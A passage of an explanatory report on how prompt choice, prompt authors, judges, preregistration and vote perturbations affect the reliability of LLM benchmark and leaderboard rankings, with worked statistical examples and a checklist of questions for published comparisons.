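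*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) simulates how much sharing an evaluator's taste can raise a model's win rate. In the simulation, two companies both sell training data and rank models, with GPT-4o playing one company's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other's. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on each company's answers, then had both companies judge the two copies on the same 805 prompts. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 39.1% when Claude did.

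Outside judges don't have to score a large share of the responses. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had two people score 50 pairs of responses without seeing its automated judges' verdicts. Half of the pairs were a random sample, and the other half were the ones on which the automated judges disagreed most. The pairs with the most disagreement help find faults in the judging, but only the random sample represents the whole study.

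Judges should assess all the models during the same period. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single models depended heavily on the day they were collected, so they ran all four models at once. If model A's lead is much larger among the people who wrote the prompts than among outside judges on the same prompts, the result depends on the writers' taste.

### Step 7: fix the prompts and analysis, and publish what was dropped

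An evaluator who can drop prompts or change the scoring after seeing the results can usually find a version in which their preferred model wins. Preregistration prevents this by recording these decisions first. The physics study mentioned above fixed its exact prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before collecting any data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further by testing six models released after it had registered its datasets, settings and exclusion rules in March 2026, so nobody could have tuned those choices to the models' results.

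Plans often need to change, so they should include a rule for changes. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) preregistered that any recorded deviation would make every claim descriptive, and it applied this rule to its fourth study. That is stricter than most comparisons need. It is usually enough to list every dropped prompt with the reason and to report the result with and without those prompts. When Chen and colleagues replaced some of their 490 scenarios for the public release, they kept the original results in an appendix.

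Landy and colleagues preregistered their own analyses but pointed out that no experiment had yet shown that preregistration reduces bias. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), also a preregistered study, adds that researchers still debate how well preregistration suits exploratory work. An evaluator can explore freely on pilot prompts and preregister only the final comparison on new ones. Readers should be suspicious if the published number of prompts differs from the registered number and no list explains the difference.

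### Correcting for deliberate selection

Sometimes an evaluator has good reason to pick certain prompts more often, for example because hard prompts are rare but informative. This doesn't have to bias the result if the evaluator knows each prompt's chance of selection. If prompt *i* had probability p<sub>i</sub> of selection, it gets a weight of 1/p<sub>i</sub>, and the estimated average is

Σ (Y<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub>) / Σ (1/p<sub>i</sub>)

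where Y<sub>i</sub> is the result on prompt *i* and the sums run over the selected prompts. A prompt with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten prompts like it in the pool, so it counts ten times.

Suppose a pool has 900 everyday prompts and 100 hard ones. The evaluator draws 90 of the everyday prompts and 50 of the hard ones:

| | Chance of selection | Weight | Prompts drawn | Wins for A | Weighted wins |
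|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 54 | 540 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | | 140 | 64 | 560 |

A's unweighted win rate is 64/140, or 46%, so B seems to be ahead. The weights add up to 1,000, so A's estimated win rate for the whole pool is 560/1,000, or 56%. If the pool doesn't match the target population, the evaluator multiplies each prompt's weight by that kind of prompt's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool.

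Unequal weights make the result less precise. These 140 prompts give about the same precision as 109 equally weighted ones. A prompt with a 1% chance of selection would count as much as ten everyday prompts.

The method can't correct for prompts that had no chance of selection, because 1/0 is undefined and no selected prompt represents them. Suppose the target population also includes 250 prompts in other languages, a fifth of the new total of 1,250, and the evaluator left them all out. A's overall win rate could be anywhere from 45%, if it would have lost all of them, to 65%, if it would have won them all, so either model might be ahead. The evaluator can give every kind of prompt at least a small chance of selection, or narrow the stated population to the prompts that could have been selected.

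Reweighting the questions left in an adversarially filtered benchmark cannot undo the filter, because the removed questions had no chance of appearing. When someone picks prompts by feel, the probability of selecting each one is unknown, so any weights for them are guesses.

### When the evaluator makes one of the models

A developer that compares its own model with rivals has an interest in the result and often controls every step. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is a well-documented case. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained two requests for help, written from opposing political viewpoints, and the company scored six models on how evenly they treated the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

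Anthropic disclosed several facts that count against its own result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, standing instructions that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Most topics concerned American politics, and all had equal weight, although Anthropic said weighting them by public importance might be better. Eleven days later, the company corrected one of Sonnet 4.5's secondary scores from 28% to 35%. It also published the prompts and grading instructions, and reported that two rivals scored slightly higher than Claude.

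As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts. According to its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted helpful-sounding answers that didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's very low score therefore depends somewhat on the choice of grader.

Because the prompts were public, outsiders could run them. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, did so with newer models. They also wrote 1,000 pairs of their own, such as requests to argue that socialism or capitalism is good, and scored the answers for balanced tone and for helpfulness:

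| Model | Anthropic's prompts | Phan and colleagues' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 56.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 48.4% |
| Phan and colleagues' own model | 98% | 78.3% |

On Anthropic's prompts, Claude was level with the best commercial models and 8 points ahead of DeepSeek, but on the new prompts it was 4 points behind DeepSeek. Claude's position therefore depends on whose test is used, though this doesn't show that Anthropic's choice of prompts favoured Claude, because the scoring changed along with the prompts. Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 on its test, 5 points more than the outside evaluators found. A different grader or system prompt could explain the gap.

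System prompts affect scores. When Phan and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its score for balanced tone rose from 39% to 51% and its helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%. Giving such instructions to only some models, as in the 2025 comparison, could therefore change the ranking.

The outsiders also had a stake in the result, since a model they had trained to be politically consistent came first on their own test. The model's 98% on Anthropic's prompts is better evidence, because someone else wrote them. A developer's claim is likewise more convincing if its model also does well on a rival's prompts, or on prompts that outside authors wrote without knowing which models would be tested.

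### Public or secret prompts

Publishing the prompts made these checks possible, but it also lets developers train on the prompts. Bansal and Maini write that when prompts are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they favour the evaluator's clients. Their example is Scale AI, which ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. They suggest that private evaluators declare such relationships. A public body without clients, such as NIST, avoids that conflict. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started to test models on data they haven't seen, initially with models that handle images as well as text.

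For a single comparison of released models, the evaluator can get the advantages of both secret and public prompts by keeping them secret until the test is over and then publishing them all. The models can't have trained on prompts that nobody had seen. To prove that the set didn't change, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the file beforehand, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

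A leaderboard that keeps testing new models needs to keep some prompts secret. It can split the prompts at random, publish one half and compare each model's scores on the public and secret halves. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it or on something very similar. With 500 prompts in each half and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so only a gap of more than about 6 points is clear evidence of this. Using the secret half also gradually exposes it, because developers can see every prompt that reaches their servers, as they can on Arena.

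## Measuring how much of a ranking comes from the prompts

Even a carefully chosen set of prompts is only one of many the evaluator could have used, so part of any ranking depends on which prompts were chosen. Evaluators can estimate the size of that part from the recorded scores. The simplest check is to resample the prompts on a computer, which takes a few minutes. The most thorough check estimates how much of the variation comes from prompt authors, wordings and judges, and requires several of each.

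### Redrawing the prompts

The bootstrap estimates how the ranking might change with another set of similar prompts. A program draws prompts at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original. It ranks the models on this new set, which must be the same for every model, then repeats the process thousands of times. If model A comes first in 98% of the draws, its lead depends little on any particular prompts.

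Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, with results for 173 systems. Two systems tied for first place with 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the draws. The third-placed system came first in 26%. The plausible ranks of the top 13 systems overlapped, so the researchers put them all in one leading tier. They drew only 268 tasks at a time because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are tied. This makes each draw noisier than the real test, so the 30% figure is probably somewhat too low.

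The top system's score also tends to be too high, because a system usually needs some luck as well as ability to come first. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' scores. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than that. To test their correction for this luck, they ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

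Some top-ranked models hold first place much more securely. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro kept first place in 94% of random halves of an 899-question test. Random halves are a fair test because they vary about as much as ordinary bootstrap draws. The model also kept first place in every draw of nine tenths of the questions, but this is much weaker evidence because such draws are nearly identical to the full test. Even on this benchmark, gaps of less than about 2 points between models could easily be due to chance.

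### A set of plausible winners

A margin of error for each model doesn't show whether the top model is the best, because the top model is whichever of many happened to score highest. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured how often the reported winner is the best model, using data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models on six benchmarks. When the prompts were redrawn, the reported winner was the best model in 0% to 58% of cases.

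The paper recommends replacing the single winner with a confidence set of plausible winners, using a method called multiple comparisons with the best. The method calculates each model's lead over every other model on the same prompts, then uses the bootstrap to estimate how large a lead can arise by chance when comparing that many models. A model stays in the set unless another model beats it by more than that margin. If three models score 71, 69 and 64 and the margin is 4 points, only the first two stay in the set.

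The set contains the best model at least 95% of the time, but it can be large. On the six benchmarks, it held between 8 and 35 models. These sizes are less surprising given that the leaderboard listed thousands of models, many of them slightly modified versions of one another. A buyer choosing between three quite different models may well get a set with only one model.

### Prompts that come in groups

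Redrawing individual prompts assumes that the prompts are independent. If they come in groups, such as several questions about one article, the evaluator should redraw whole groups. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) did both for a benchmark of research ideas, with 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups. Redrawing groups made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the four models the paper lists kept the same order in all 10,000 draws.

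The ranking in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) was much less stable. The last-ranked model stayed last in 99% of draws and the seventh stayed seventh in 86%, but the order of the other models was unstable. One model had results for only three prompts, so about 4% of the draws included none of them and were unusable.

For this report's main concern, each group is the set of prompts written by one author. Authors differ in what they ask. Among the 115 active Arena users in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), one asked about only four main topics, mostly about history and government, while another covered more than 20. These differences are a reason to expect one model's lead to vary between authors, but they don't measure how much it varies.

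### An example with 400 prompts

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 400 prompts and that A scores 5 percentage points higher on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between their scores has a variance of 0.0036 between authors and 0.20 within authors. The first figure means that A's long-run lead differs from author to author with a standard deviation of 6 points. If *k* authors write *m* prompts each, the standard error of A's lead is

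√(0.0036/*k* + 0.20/(*km*))

An analyst who ignores the authors would divide the total variance of 0.2036 by 400 instead. In the table, *z* is the lead divided by its standard error, and a value of about 2 or more usually counts as good evidence of a real difference.

| Analysis | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring authors | 2.3 points | 2.2 |
| 4 authors with 100 prompts each | 3.7 points | 1.3 |
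| 40 authors with 10 prompts each | 2.4 points | 2.1 |

If four people wrote the prompts, an analyst who ignores authorship will report a statistically significant lead that the data don't support. The standard error can't fall below 3 points however many prompts the four write, so *z* for a 5-point lead can't exceed 1.7. With 40 authors, ignoring authorship makes little difference.

With these variances, authors account for about 1.8% of the total, close to the typical figure for survey interviewers. If they accounted for 5%, as in the earlier table of design effects, the standard error with four authors would be 5.5 points.

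In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the variance between authors from the spread of their average gaps, as survey researchers do with interviewers. With 100 prompts per author, the averages would have a variance of about 0.0056. Chance accounts for 0.20/100 = 0.0020, leaving 0.0036 for differences between authors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that similarly accounts for variation between groups of prompts, without estimating the two variances separately.

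Neither method works well with only four authors. Their averages would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points in this example, but a sample of four is compatible with a true value anywhere from 4 to 28. The evaluator couldn't tell whether the authors differed by more than chance would produce. The cut-off for *z* would also rise from about 2 to 3.2, so the 95% interval for A's lead would run from −7 to +17 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that standard intervals fail with small samples, including samples of grouped questions.

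### Removing the most influential votes

Another kind of check looks for the smallest change to the data that would produce a different winner. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, did this for votes on Chatbot Arena and similar platforms. Trying every combination is impractical, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs. Their algorithm takes a shortcut:

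1. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and finds the two closest models on either side of a boundary, such as first and second place.
2. For each vote, including votes on other models, it estimates how much the gap between the two would shrink without that vote.
3. It removes the votes with the largest estimated effects, up to a set limit, and fits the model again.
4. If the order hasn't changed, it moves on to the next closest pair.

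Surprising votes have the most influence. If a model is expected to win 95% of its comparisons with a weak opponent, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it. On Chatbot Arena, removing two such losses changed the leader. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost once to the model in 43rd place and once to the model in 45th, and it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview when those votes were removed.

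| Data | Removals that changed the leader | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The algorithm refits the model after removing the votes, so every reversal it reports is real. But it can miss reversals, so a ranking that passes the test may still be unstable.

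The Chatbot Arena result shows that the top two models were practically tied. It doesn't show that anyone manipulated the votes, that the two prompts were bad or that the wrong model was first. The basketball ranking was nearly as fragile, and that is no reason to discount the games. Each vote combines a prompt, two answers and one person's taste, so the test can't show which of these was responsible.

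The percentage of votes removed can also be misleading. Suppose two models meet *n* times and the leader is *z* standard errors ahead. The leader has about *z*√*n* more wins than losses, so removing that many of its wins creates a tie. Erasing a lead of three standard errors means removing 300 of 10,000 votes (3%), but 3,000 of a million (0.3%). With enough votes, a lead that chance can't plausibly explain can still depend on a tiny share of them.

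Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench was more robust because it has carefully designed prompts and expert judges. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also ranks only six models, and the test depends heavily on how far apart the models are. Huang and colleagues suggest that arenas should filter out uninformative prompts. This would make rankings more stable, but like any method of choosing prompts for how well they separate models, it would also change which prompts the ranking represents.

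### Adding, flipping and targeting votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, dropped, added or reversed votes in seven datasets. On Chatbot Arena, reversing three votes or dropping five changed which model ranked first. Huang and colleagues needed to drop only two votes from a dataset of the same size, so such searches don't always find the smallest number.

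Changing 30 votes at random barely affected the overall ranking. The targeted results therefore describe a worst case, and the random ones are a better guide to the effect of chance. Reversing the order of two models so clearly that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped also took about 13 times as many changes.

Removing an entire model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model on Chatbot Arena, and with it 6.2% of the comparisons, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. The mix of opponents, as well as the mix of prompts, can therefore affect a ranking.

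Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of prompts in *Leaderboard Hacking*, where one test changed only what people asked and not their preferences. Starting with about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, they found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 more votes in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places, with Reka Core going from 33rd to 18th after Hungarian prompts were added and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd after Croatian ones. When they chose the added votes by prompt features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, models rose by up to 14 places.

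These figures probably overstate what a real attack would achieve. The added votes were copies of existing ones, and a language needed only 20 votes to qualify. With about 40 languages to choose from, a model's best language will often be one in which it did well by chance, and copying those votes exaggerates the effect. New Hungarian prompts would presumably help Reka Core less. Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, and Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes.

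The same arithmetic applies without cheating, for instance if a website suddenly becomes popular in Hungary. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. This limits the influence of any one group, much as clone-invariant ratings limit the influence of copies.

### Dividing the variation into components

Redrawing or removing prompts can show that a ranking is unstable, but not why. A variance-component analysis, called a G-study in generalizability theory, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the prompts, their authors, their wording and the judges. These sources must vary separately in the data, for example by having several judges score the same responses. A statistical program then fits a mixed model with a term for each source.

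The first section gave some of Messing's results for a safety test and the MMLU exam. The main shares of the variance in the average score were:

| Source | Safety test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20.8% | 79.9% |
| Models doing better or worse on particular prompts | not estimated | 10.5% |
| Strictness of judges | 43.8% | no judges |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% | no judges |
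| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% | no judges |
| Wording in general | under 0.5% | 2.7% |

These shares describe the uncertainty in an average score, not in a ranking. Most of the 79.9% on MMLU is question difficulty, which cancels out when models are compared. The 10.5% does not cancel out, so it is more relevant to comparing them.

The shares also depend on what the evaluator allows to vary. Messing left out a fifth wording of the MMLU instructions that did not ask for a letter, so many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to about 70%. A large wording effect may therefore come from one faulty prompt.

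Messing examined the effect of the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The published error bars, which covered only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for different tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

A ranking can be reliable even when differences between models explain little of the variance in scores. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), a language model scored the accuracy of 256,634 Arena responses from 0 to 10. Differences between the models' average scores explained only 9% of the variance, and the other 91% was between responses from the same model.

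That 91% combines several things: how hard the prompt was, how well it suited the model, chance differences between responses to the same prompt, and the judge's mistakes. It would be wrong to conclude that prompts determine 91% of the ranking. The scores had a standard deviation of 3.0, so the models' averages differed by about 0.9 points and individual responses from one model by about 2.9. With ten responses per model, the standard error of an average would be 0.9, as large as the differences between models. With 1,000 responses it would be 0.09, which is small enough to separate most of them. (Models on Arena also face different prompts, so some of the 9% may come from the prompts too.)

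To separate the effect of the prompt from chance, researchers need more than one response from each model to the same prompt. Fradkin and colleagues found that when the same model answered a prompt repeatedly, a user's estimated satisfaction varied by about as much as the user would gain from choosing the best model for that prompt. An analysis with one response per prompt would count both the chance variation and the gain from choosing the best model as model-by-prompt interaction.

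A small pilot is usually enough to show where to spend money. On the safety test, Messing calculated that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, would lower it by only a further 5%.

### Why more prompts cannot remove variation between judges

Suppose the same judges score every model on every prompt. Leaving out smaller terms, the error variance of a model's score relative to the others is

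σ²<sub>model × prompt</sub>/*n* + σ²<sub>model × judge</sub>/*J*

where *n* is the number of prompts and *J* the number of judges. The second term arises because judges favour different models, for example if one likes long answers and another likes short ones. A judge who prefers A's style will prefer it on the thousandth prompt as well as on the first, so dividing by the number of prompts would make no sense.

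If the variance is 400 for prompts and 4 for judges, one judge and 100 prompts give a standard error of 2.8 points. Using 10,000 prompts lowers it to 2.0, and adding more prompts can't bring it below that. Four judges and 400 prompts give a standard error of 1.4 points with 1,600 judgments instead of 10,000.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated this limit from 350,000 judgments by nine language models. With a single judge scoring MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, the generalizability coefficient could not exceed 0.60, however many prompts the judge scored. With only the six most current judges, the limit was 0.80 for MT-Bench and between 0.83 and 0.93 for three other sets of prompts. The limit always exists, but with good judges it may be high enough not to matter.

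It nearly disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately. The limit rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators still need to show each pair in both orders.

Judges also differ in overall strictness. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that individual MT-Bench scores varied more between prompts than between judges, but that strictness accounted for over 94% of the variance once the scores were averaged over the prompts. Differences in strictness affect comparisons between studies that used different judges, but not comparisons in which the same judge scores all the models.

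Naive error bars become less reliable as the number of comparisons grows, because they keep narrowing around a value based on one judge's opinion. In Messing's simulation with Arena data, 95% intervals from a single judge and a single wording were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the correct value only 78% of the time.

Repeating the same judgment does not replace adding judges, and its failures can be easy to miss. In Anand's study, the service that ran the models initially returned a stored copy of the first answer for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

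### Biases these methods cannot detect

All these methods rearrange or reweight data that the evaluator already has, so none can detect a bias that all the prompt authors share. Suppose that all 40 authors in the 400-prompt example are software engineers, who make up 40% of the intended users, and that A leads by 5 points on their prompts. If B leads by 5 points on the other users' prompts, B is ahead by 1 point overall (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5). But every redrawn set contains only engineers' prompts, so most will show A in the lead.

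A topic missing from the prompts also goes undetected. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings differ substantially between the subjects in MMLU, and they argue that intervals for ranks should account for this variation. Redrawing whole subjects accounts for it, but can't show how the models would rank on a subject that MMLU leaves out. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test without any coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete results. Only new prompts from other people, or a comparison of the prompt set with records of real use, can reveal such gaps.

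### Questions to ask about a published comparison

- Whose prompts is the result meant to represent, and who chose the ones in the test?
- How many people or sources did the prompts come from, and do the error bars allow for this?
- Did every model get the same prompts? If not, what made the prompts equally difficult?
- Which other models could plausibly be first?
- Does the order change without any one author, topic or language?
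- How many judges were there, and did they agree on the order of the models?
- Has anyone found the same order with prompts from an independent source?
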